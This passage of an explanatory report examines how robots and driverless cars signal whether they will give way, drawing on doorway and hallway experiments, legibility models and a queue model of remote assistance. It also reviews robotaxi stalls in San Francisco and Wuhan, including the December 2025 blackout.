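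Participants first read either that the robot was programmed to give priority to people or that it would not always do so. In one round the robot said nothing, and roughly a third to a half of each group would have let it go first. In the next round it either asked ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"), and explained that the food would get cold. The table shows how many then intended to let it go first. Two groups in each column expected the robot to wait.

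| What participants expected | Robot asked | Robot gave a command |
|---|---|---|
| It would go first | 83% | 65% |
| It would wait | 62% and 68% | 50% and 56% |

Having the robot speak at all helped more than having it ask rather than command. The three differences between the columns all favoured the polite request, but none was statistically significant, and with fewer than 60 people per group, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Participants found the command less acceptable. They also disliked the robot more if they had meant to go first and it went ahead anyway. In several groups, they were more willing to give way to an imagined human courier who behaved the same way.

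All these figures describe what people said they would do, and waiting in front of a screen differs from standing in a hallway with heavy bags. An earlier trial with a real robot was less encouraging. Babel, Kraus and Baumann's *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* cites a study by Thomas and Vaughan (2018) in which a small robot claimed the right of way at a door through its movements alone. People gave way in only half the encounters, and some said they would have liked the robot to ask aloud.

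### Waymo's more assertive cars

The robotaxi company Waymo has since made its cars less ready to give way. Bindley (2025) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that, for years, anyone who reached a stop sign at the same time as a Waymo could expect it to wait. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

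One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, told Bindley that she now takes Waymos downtown without hesitation. A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crosswalk. Police stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn, which Bindley gives as an example of how the cars now bend traffic laws. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking.

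Bindley also describes a Waymo that, at a four-way stop with several lanes, set off together with the car beside it and so did not have to wait for its own turn. These accounts are anecdotes, and the report gives no figures on delays before and after the change. Waymo says its cars have had 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure does not separate the older, more hesitant driving from the new.

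## Why a stopped machine is hard to read

A right of way settles who goes first only if each party can see whether the other is using it. A car that keeps rolling towards a crossing is plainly not giving way, but a stopped car looks the same from the outside whether it is letting someone else go first, is about to set off, or has failed and is waiting for remote assistance.

Suppose a person reaches a doorway where a robot has just halted. From experience, they put the chance that it is giving way at 40 percent, that it is about to move at 40 percent, and that it has failed at 20 percent. In any one second, a robot that is giving way has a 95 percent chance of staying still, one that is about to move has a 70 percent chance, and a failed one is certain to stay still. A robot that is giving way also backs up slightly in 30 percent of encounters, while each of the others does so in 1 percent.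 The table uses these invented figures to show how the person should revise their estimate under Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicts what they saw.

| Explanation | Before | After a one-second halt | After a short retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is giving way | 40% | 44% | 95% |
| The robot is about to move | 40% | 33% | 3% |
| The robot has failed | 20% | 23% | 2% |

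A one-second halt hardly changes the estimate, because the robot would probably have stood still that long in any case. After five seconds, the chance that the robot is about to move falls to 12 percent, but the person still can't tell a robot that is giving way from a broken one.

The calculation also assumes that the robot is equally likely to set off in every second. A robot with a restart timer, like the machines in the timer model, is more likely to move the longer it has stood, so the person grows more confident that it is giving way as its restart approaches.

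### Legibility and predictability

Roboticists use the term *legibility* for how quickly and surely an observer can infer a robot's intention from its behaviour. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, turned this idea into mathematics. Let *ξ* be the robot's path, which takes until time *T*, and let *g*\* be its true goal. At time *t*, an observer who has seen the path so far gives the true goal a probability of *P*(*g*\* | *ξ*₀→ₜ). In the form that *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses, the legibility of the path is

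∫ *P*(*g*\* | *ξ*₀→ₜ) · *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where both integrals run from 0 to *T*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at the beginning, so early evidence counts for more. The result is the observer's average confidence in the right answer, and it would be 1 if they were certain from the start.

*Predictability* involves the opposite inference, from goal to movement. An observer who knows the goal expects a certain path, usually the shortest, and a movement is predictable if it matches that expectation. Dragan and colleagues showed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

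For example, suppose a robot faces two doors 6 metres ahead, one a metre to the left of its centre line and the other a metre to the right. It needs to go through the right-hand door. It can drive straight to the door, or it can veer right until it is directly in front of the door, 2 metres forward of where it started, and then drive straight ahead. The second path is 15 centimetres longer.

To predict what an observer will think, a designer needs a model of the observer. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses a model in which the observer assigns each goal *g* a probability proportional to exp(−*C*/*λ*), where *C* is the cost of reaching *g* and *λ* is larger for people who pay less attention. In the table, *C* is the remaining distance to each door and *λ* is 0.2 metres.

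| Moment | Straight path | Swing to the right | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 metres ahead, if moving | 69% | 91% | 50% |
| 4 metres ahead, if moving | 95% | 98% | 50% |

If the three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the legibility is 0.64 for the straight path, 0.72 for the swing and 0.50 for standing still. The straight path is the most predictable, but the swing gives the observer useful evidence sooner, while they still have time to react. A robot that stands still doesn't change the observer's initial estimate.

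A robot should exaggerate its movements only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had novices judge paths that a program had optimised for legibility. Moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer, but too much confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. The program therefore needs a limit on how far a path may depart from what people expect.

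### Halts on streets and in an airport

Barry Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and two colleagues studied how people read driverless cars in traffic. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while testing the cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples.

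A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street, where there is no pedestrian crossing. As a driverless car approaches and slows down, the two adults wave it on. The car stops next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross just as the car starts moving, so they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

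The adults had waved the car on, but it had not gone. After 11 seconds, they had good reason to think it was giving way. A human driver would have gone when they waved or, to let them cross, would probably have waved back. Brown says the scene resembles the main problem the researchers found, in which a car stops to avoid hitting pedestrians and then drives at them because it has failed to interpret their signals. Other videos show cars that seem to be waiting for another driver but set off just as that driver does.

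The researchers named this the "halting problem", after an unrelated theorem about computer programs. Their videos show that it happens but not how often, because enthusiasts choose what to upload and the researchers studied selected scenes closely instead of counting them.

Cleaning robots cause similar confusion indoors. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two models, one chest-high and one hip-high, for six hours at a large European airport. In one scene, a couple and a mother with her child are walking across a hall towards a robot when it stops directly in their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way by the time they arrived.

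Both pairs stop too. For a few seconds nothing happens, and then they walk around the robot, one pair on each side. Almost at once it starts moving again, into the new path of the mother and child. The mother has to pull the child along, nearly at a run, to get past, and the robot turns slightly towards them as they go.

Brown and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who steps aside is also signaling others to adjust. Two people who meet in a hall keep adjusting in this way, and each can see what the other has decided. The robot did the opposite of what the detour called for.

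In another scene, a robot heads for a small gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side. The second person widens the gap further. The robot turns its wheel fully right, then left, and finally drives around the queue, forcing the third person to move too. People have made room twice, but they can't tell whether the robot detected it.

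Brown and colleagues chose these scenes because they show the trouble clearly. The researchers add that the robots got around without difficulty much of the time. But the cleaning staff sometimes had to take over the controls, and preferred to use the robots at night, when the gates were quieter.

### Retreating to give way

A robot that wants to give way can show it by moving. In *Back-off* (2021), Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler tested a *retreat*, a short backward movement that signals that the other party may go first. They first showed videos to 167 people at their university and in public places. Viewers found the retreat easier to understand than three other ways of moving.

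The researchers then had 78 participants meet a real robot at a bottleneck. The robot either stopped and waited, backed up 19 centimetres over 1 second, or backed up 54 centimetres over 3 seconds. The short retreat helped people get through more efficiently than the plain stop did, but only in the second encounter.

How far a robot needs to retreat depends on its size. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots*, Reinhardt and Bengler (2021) had 50 participants set the distance in virtual reality for delivery robots between 17.5 centimetres and 1.2 metres long. Participants chose longer retreats for larger robots, and seeing the robot from the front or the side made little difference. People tend to underestimate distances in virtual reality, so the exact lengths may not carry over to a real corridor.

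Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, compared a retreat with four other cues in an online survey. Their 102 participants watched videos, filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, of a robot that reached a doorway and did one of the following:

- It stopped abruptly.
- It slowed down over the last metre and then stopped.
- It stopped and backed up 10 centimetres.
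- It stopped and turned 40 degrees away from the door.
- It stopped and turned towards the door and back twice, like someone waving another person through.

After each video, participants said who should go first. They correctly chose themselves in 85 percent of cases when the robot retreated and in 75 percent when it only stopped. They also rated the retreat 0.8 points easier to understand on a 7-point scale and trusted it slightly more. The researchers had expected the waving movement to do best because it was the most human-like, but a quarter of participants misread it, and many of them were confident.

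Participants who misread a cue thought the robot should go first. At a real door, they and the robot would each wait for the other. If people behaved as they answered, a deadlock would begin in one in four encounters when the robot simply stopped, and in about one in seven when it retreated.

These percentages may overstate how well each of the five cues worked. The robot was giving way in every video participants judged, so someone who always answered "me" would have scored 100 percent. The survey did not test whether people would also recognise a robot that intended to go first, and participants did not have to step in front of a moving machine.

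A planning program produced much the same movement for a car without being told how to signal. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) modelled a human driver as someone who picks the actions that best serve their aims. The program learned those aims from examples of human driving, then planned the simulated car's movements using the driver's predicted response. When the task was to get the driver to cross an intersection first, the car backed up slightly, which in the model made crossing more attractive to the driver.

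The result suggests that a retreat works partly because it gives the other party more room, and not only because of what it communicates. But the car relied on its model of the driver, and a car on a real road can only retreat if there is free space behind it.

### Showing whose turn it is

A robot can also make its intention clear before anyone has to stop. Thomas and Vaughan tried this in a follow-up to their 2018 doorway trial. *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) describes both trials. In each, 20 participants carried papers through a doorway while a robot came the other way. Whoever started nearer the door was supposed to go first.

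The first robot did not estimate whose turn it was until it and the person had already met. When its way was blocked, it backed up 15 centimetres, then waited 2 seconds before advancing if it was meant to have priority and 8 seconds if it wasn't. This left the person to decide what to do while both stood still.

On its way to the door, the second robot checked whether it or the person was nearer. If the person was nearer, it pulled over well before the doorway, on the side away from the person's path. If the robot was nearer, it sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. It also changed the colour of its lights and chirped whenever it switched behaviour.

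People let the second robot take its turn in 65 percent of encounters where they could choose freely, compared with 51 percent for the first. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. Thomas also changed the robot's path, speed, lights and sounds together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The person and robot reached their destinations in an average of 12.8 seconds when people respected the second robot's turn, compared with 18.7 seconds when they didn't.

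Clearer signals had drawbacks. Errors spoiled 11 of the 200 encounters in the second study, up from 5 in the first, mostly when the person and the robot both tried to go first. Opinions of the robot also became more divided. One participant called the encounters "better than human" because there was no awkwardness over who should go first. Three said a robot should never have the right of way, compared with one in the first study. Some of the harshest comments came from people who had understood the robot's intention and given way, but felt the robot had forced them to.

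### How people learn a machine's habits

Most people who meet a robot in a laboratory are seeing it for the first time. In the trial by Reinhardt and colleagues, the differences between the retreats and the plain stop had nearly disappeared by the third encounter, when people lost only the short time they needed to notice the robot. A regular visitor to a building may therefore cope with a robot that simply stops, as long as it always does the same thing next. An airport passenger who meets a cleaning robot once lacks that experience.

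A signal can even become a nuisance once people know what it means. In *I Get It Already!* (Knight, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a hidden operator steered a wooden chair on top of a robotic vacuum cleaner and tried to get it past people doing a word puzzle at a high table. The chair paused in front of the person, turned from side to side, or moved forward and back. Each of the 28 participants saw all three behaviours in random order. The table shows how many moved out of the way.

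| Encounter | Pause | Side to side | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Second | 20% | 44% | 0% |
| Third | 25% | 60% | 10% |

In the first encounter, nobody made way for a chair that paused. Some participants thought it wanted their attention or was offering them a seat. People responded only when it moved forward and back. But after they had seen the chair squeeze past, or had worked out what its movements meant, they moved more often for the gentler signals and mostly ignored the insistent forward-and-back movement, which they rated rudest and scariest.

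Each percentage comes from only about nine people, and participants made way in just 20 percent of all encounters. The side-to-side turn was also noisy, so its sound may have drawn as much attention as its movement. Still, the pattern gives designers a reason to use a clear signal with strangers and a subtler one with people who have met the machine before. Knight and colleagues recommend that machines be informative at first and avoid communicating too much later.

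### Showing which side to pass on

In a hallway, people mainly need to know which side a robot will pass them on. Goyal and colleagues compared several kinds of legible movement in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth to put stickers on boards while a robot drove the other way. All versions of the robot used the same basic planner but differed in which intention their movement was meant to show.

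The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the two were on course to pass safely, with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot tried to show | Seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 | 23% |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 | 18% |
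| The side the person seemed least likely to take | 1.16 | 19% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 9% |

The robot that tried to show its destination did worst, even though it followed the legibility formula. Driving straight down a hallway shows which end the robot is heading for, but a person coming the other way already knows that and still can't tell which side the robot will pass on. The formula measures how well people can infer *g*\*, so the designer has to choose a *g*\* that people need to know. At a doorway, this would be whether the robot will go or wait.

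Participants rated the two robots that chose their passing side to suit the person as more competent than the others. The robot with a fixed side resolved the ambiguity in the encounter about as early as one of the adaptive robots, but some people complained that it did not adapt to how they walked. Its results suggest that early signalling helps by itself, since only about half of its passes were on the side people usually preferred.

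The timing measure doesn't measure only what people understood, because a robot that moves aside early increases the clearance even if the person hasn't noticed. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The robot also never moved faster than 0.33 metres per second, and it met only one person at a time.

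A second group of 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The observer model represents such distraction as a larger *λ*. If *λ* doubled in the two-door example, an observer who saw the robot swing right would be only about 77 percent sure of its goal after 2 metres, instead of 91 percent.

The distracted participants rated all the robots about the same. But the two adaptive robots still resolved encounters earlier, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. This is encouraging for streets and stations where people are looking at their phones, although these participants knew a robot was coming and walked more slowly than the first group.

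### Signals that mislead

A clear signal does harm if the machine then does something else. In the doorway example at the start, the retreat was informative because robots that were about to move hardly ever backed up. If 10 percent of them backed up because their planners often revised routes, a person who saw a retreat could be only 74 percent sure, rather than 95 percent, that the robot was giving way. Someone who trusts the signal is also more likely to be in the machine's path when the plan changes.

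A stop-if-uncertain rule makes such changes likely. Suppose a robot retreats because its estimate of the risk *r* is above its threshold *θ*. The person hesitates, *r* falls below *θ*, and the robot sets off again just as the person accepts its offer. The rule depends only on the current risk, not on what the robot has just led the person to expect.

A designer could have a robot that has backed away stay put until the person has passed or walked off. But someone who has stopped to read a message may do neither, so the robot needs some way to show that it is no longer giving way. If it restarts after a time limit, it repeats the mistake of the car at the kerb. It could instead edge forward, as Google's cars began doing at four-way stops.

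Changing a signal causes fewer problems when it happens early. The adaptive robots in the hallway could switch sides to suit the person, and people preferred them to the robot that never changed. In the airport, the robot restarted after people had already chosen a way around it, so they had to hurry to correct their course.

A person may also fail to see a signal meant for them. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, points out that most planners for legible movement ignore the observer's limited field of view, so a robot may make its clearest movement where nobody is looking. Their planner places the movement where a particular observer can see it. With several people around, a robot would also have to show which of them it is letting through. Hetherington and colleagues raise this issue about their own cues, and ask how pedestrians behind a robot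 would react when it backs towards them.

Two machines can misread each other in the same way. Thomas ran 44 valid trials in which two copies of the first doorway robot met each other, one set to wait 2 seconds and the other 8. In four trials, each robot registered the other as advancing, and both retreated. The difference in their waiting times helped them get through on the second attempt.

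## Stalls of driverless cars, from one street to a whole fleet

Robotaxi companies run hundreds of cars with the same software in one city, so these cars often encounter each other. When a car is unsure, it may stop in a traffic lane and wait for remote assistance. The same problem, such as a dark traffic light or a flooded street, can stop many other cars at the same time. The table sorts five recorded stalls by cause.

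| Stall | What held the cars up | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end street in San Francisco, December 2025 | Two cars had touched, and a third could not pass | Plain failure |
| Blackout in San Francisco, December 2025 | Too few people to answer the cars' requests | Overload, with some cars blocking others |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | A suspected fault in the operator's system | Plain failure |
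| Fireworks in San Francisco, July 2026 | Crowds and heavy traffic | Probably freezing, with lines behind stopped cars |
| Floods in San Francisco, November 2026 | Water on the road | Freezing |

The table contains no livelock and no certain deadlock. In a deadlock, cars wait for one another in a closed circle, but most of these cars were waiting for a person's answer, for the car in front or for a clear road. A livelock may have occurred without anyone proving it, because a bystander's video doesn't show which rules the cars follow.

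### Three cars on a dead-end street

KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes the smallest of these stalls. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymo cars touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street. They stayed where they were and blocked a third Waymo coming downhill. A neighbour trying to leave his garage called it a "Waymo standoff". Eventually a man in a yellow vest came to deal with the cars. The stall drew more than 3 million views on TikTok.

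Two cars had stopped after a collision, as human drivers must, and the third had no room to pass. After the contact, this was no longer a *stand-off* in the strict sense, which is an encounter where the parties don't know who will go first. Stopping is a sensible default after a collision because a car that moves on can make things worse, as Cruise's 2023 pedestrian accident showed. The two cars may have misjudged each other before they touched, as Winfield's dancing robots did, but Waymo has not published what each car predicted.

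Two driverless cars can get into a true deadlock, like the robots in the narrow corridor, if they meet head-on in a street where parked cars on both sides leave room for only one to pass. Human drivers usually work out who is closer to a gap, and that driver reverses. Two cars running the same program may both wait, or may both keep reversing and driving forward again at the same time. The problem is harder if other cars have pulled up behind both of them, because the last car in one of the lines has to reverse first.

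A company could resolve a standoff between two of its own cars by ordering one to reverse, as TCAS gives two aircraft opposite advice. This requires software that considers both cars together. Cars from different companies would need an agreed rule.

Stalls more often begin with one hesitant car and a line behind it. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, told California regulators about a taxi driver who was stuck for many minutes behind five Waymos in an alley because the first would not make a turn. KTVU reports a similar jam outside a garage, where one car had trouble getting in and several Waymos blocked the street in both directions. The first car in these lines isn't waiting for any of the cars behind it, so the line clears once it moves and is not a deadlock.

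The cars behind may then stop at the same place for the same reason. Suppose five cars are in line at a dark traffic light, and each asks for help only when it reaches the front. If every answer takes two minutes, the fifth car gets its answer ten minutes after the first car asks.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But a car may also request a "confirmation check" from remote assistance to make sure it is choosing the safest option, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

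Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the cars wait at the junction until an assistant responds to their request, and that assistants usually respond promptly. The cars are thus following a stop-if-uncertain rule that depends on a person's response.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's own account. The following timeline draws on both filings.

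| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
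| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. But the car stopped at the substation was already in firefighters' way almost three hours before the surge in requests, and they had to move it themselves before more fire engines could get in. The city's filing doesn't say why the car stopped, so the incident doesn't disprove Waymo's claim.

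Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to collect the other cars, 63 in all according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

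SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. The cars averaged at least one stop for every 5.7 hours in the area. The true rate was higher, since many of them were not there for the full 11 hours.

Most encounters with dark traffic lights went well. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, more than four for every recorded stop, and Waymo says some of those stops happened away from dark lights, in ordinary congestion or behind other vehicles. But the count leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, and the Taxi Workers Alliance points out that much shorter stops can cause long backups when the lights are out.

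SFMTA, which runs the city's buses and trams, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the count is far too low because staff were too busy to write reports. In seven of the incidents, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, though the filing does not record the effect on the patient. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown.

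Emergency dispatchers trying to report the stalled cars called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted Waymo's chief executive.

### How one shared question overloads the staff

A hypothetical fleet of 200 cars shows how such a backlog forms. The company has 20 assistants who each take one minute to answer a request, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks for help once an hour, or about 3.3 requests a minute across the fleet. If the cars ask independently, the chance of more than 20 requests in a given minute is less than one in ten billion. The company seems to have six times as many assistants as it needs.

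Then the lights go out, and each moving car asks for a confirmation every eight minutes, or 0.125 times a minute. If all 200 cars kept moving, they would send 25 requests a minute, five more than the assistants can answer. The backlog stops growing at some point, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off when the moving cars send exactly 20 requests a minute:

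- moving cars = 20 / 0.125 = 160
- stuck cars = 200 − 160 = 40
- time stuck = 40 / 20 = 2 minutes

Each car spends one of those minutes waiting for a free assistant and the other waiting for the answer itself.

Now suppose each answer takes two minutes, perhaps because dark junctions are hard to judge on a screen. The assistants can then answer only 10 requests a minute, the number that 80 moving cars send. The other 120 cars are stuck, each for 12 minutes. Doubling the time per answer triples the number of stuck cars and makes each wait six times as long.

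| Situation | Cars stuck at any time | Minutes stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one-minute answers | 3 | 1 |
| Blackout, one-minute answers | 40 | 2 |
| Blackout, two-minute answers | 120 | 12 |
| The same, with half the cars off the road | 20 | 2 |
| The same, with all the cars but a fifth as many requests from each | 10 | 2 |

Staffing for average demand works if cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, they all need help with the same problem at once. If each answer takes two minutes, the company would need 40 assistants to avoid a backlog, which is 12 times as many as are busy on an ordinary day, and few companies would pay to keep that many available in case of a blackout.

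The last two rows of the table show cheaper remedies. The company can take half its cars off the road early enough for the assistants to keep up with the rest. It can also tell every car that the power is out, so the cars don't need to send the question.

Waymo chose the second of these. It said it had introduced confirmation checks out of caution when it first put its cars on the road, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. This fits the model, in which a fleet of 100 cars has no backlog. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights sets off an internal alert. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

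The model leaves out how stuck cars affect traffic. A car that waits 12 minutes at a junction holds up the cars behind it, and any robotaxis among them may also ask for help, adding to the number of requests.

### A failure of the cars or of the company?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the blackout stalls an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the company should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

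The figures support his point about timing. In the model, sending half the cars home beforehand cuts the number of stuck cars from 120 to 20, but a car that is already stuck can't go home. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had not stopped at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely.

Software and management are harder to separate than Koopman suggests. By deciding when a car should ask for help, engineers also determined how many assistants the company would need on a bad day. Each car followed a rule that was reasonable for one car, so an engineer who tested the cars one at a time would never have seen the backlog.

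Experts first thought the cars might have lost contact with their assistants, since the blackout had also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, considers this and two other explanations. The assistants may have offered advice that the cars' software rejected, or the company may have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would explain. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, though it does not rule out the others.

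Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. The Taxi Workers Alliance included a photograph of at least ten Waymos lined up near one junction in North Beach. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which Smith thinks is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

Handling requests in the wrong order could produce a real deadlock. Suppose that each assistant stays with a car until it moves, and that all of them are helping cars stuck behind other robotaxis that also need help. The cars in front block the road while they wait for an assistant, but no assistant becomes free until the road clears. This meets all four conditions for deadlock. There is no evidence that it happened in San Francisco. A company can prevent it by having assistants help the first car in each line before the others.

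Smith says the jams also show why the industry needs a stricter definition of a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as one that still needs a person ready to take over.

#### The city hearing

San Francisco's city legislators questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. The company apologised for the disruption and said that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to calls on the first-responder hotline. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars or to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

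Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representatives agreed that this should not be first responders' job. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the 30 seconds a new state law allows with the roughly 50 minutes a dispatcher had spent on the phone.

The city can't impose conditions because the state regulates robotaxis. SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants regulators to go further and set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

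### The Wuhan standstill

A little over three months after the blackout, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, although the streets were in order. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. The police attributed the stalls to a suspected system failure and said that nobody was injured. Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026) reports that some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours.

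*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report by FintecDaily on the service's return, describes one passenger's stalled ride. The car turned a corner and stopped, and its screen announced that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, nobody had come. The passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and then got out of the car. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), on the Chinese portal 凤凰网, reports that another passenger's emergency button repeatedly cut off the call, and that it took more than 20 calls to customer service to reach someone.

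If the police are right, the cars stopped because something failed, not because they were unsure about other people on the road, so no traffic rule or signal between the cars would have helped. More assistants might have calmed the passengers, but they could not have got the cars moving by answering a question, the way assistants did in San Francisco.

A stop default may still have turned the fault into a traffic jam. FintecDaily cites an industry insider who thought something unexpected had probably triggered the cars' safety checks, which then stopped them on purpose. This explanation remains a guess, because Baidu had not published the exact cause as of September. If a fault in a shared system triggers the same stop default in every car, it creates a hundred obstacles at once instead of one, and repair crews have to drive through them.

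The Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's had. A few weeks after the standstill, China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide. Companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to other cities. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the government allowed permits again in July. In early August, Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's districts, away from the busiest parts of the centre.

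### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's blackout fix removed one source of uncertainty that could affect all its cars at once, but other events can create new ones. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the mayor says the cars struggled as the number of vehicles and pedestrians grew before the show, and by the end were standing in traffic lanes and trapping shuttle buses. The power was on, so a warning about dark traffic lights would not have helped.

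Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars often travel in a long line. If the first one doesn't know what to do, he said, "the rest turn into paperweights". A Waymo spokesperson said the company had successfully supported other large events, including football World Cup matches.

Heavy rain caused the next large disruption. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that on 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, in one of the few lanes drivers could still use. Stopping kept the car out of the flood but moved some of the danger to the people behind it, who had to go around it through deeper water.

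Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects two riders' accounts. One had spent an hour and a half trying to cross the city in a car that pulled over about ten times because of flooded streets. Nobody was reacting to the car, and the flooding didn't depend on what it did, so its repeated stopping and starting was not a livelock. The other rider's car stopped at a junction on Fell Street, and three specialists, working in turn, took half an hour of false starts to move it to the right-hand lane. In the queue model, a request like that would occupy an assistant for as long as 30 ordinary ones.

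According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had followed the forecast, reduced its fleet before the storm, and suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Cars had already stalled by then. Four days later, with more rain and very high tides on the way, the mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to stop before the next storm arrived, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). Koopman had recommended something close to this after the blackout, but stopping early leaves people without the service just when other transport may be failing too.

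### How often cars stall, and how often they crash

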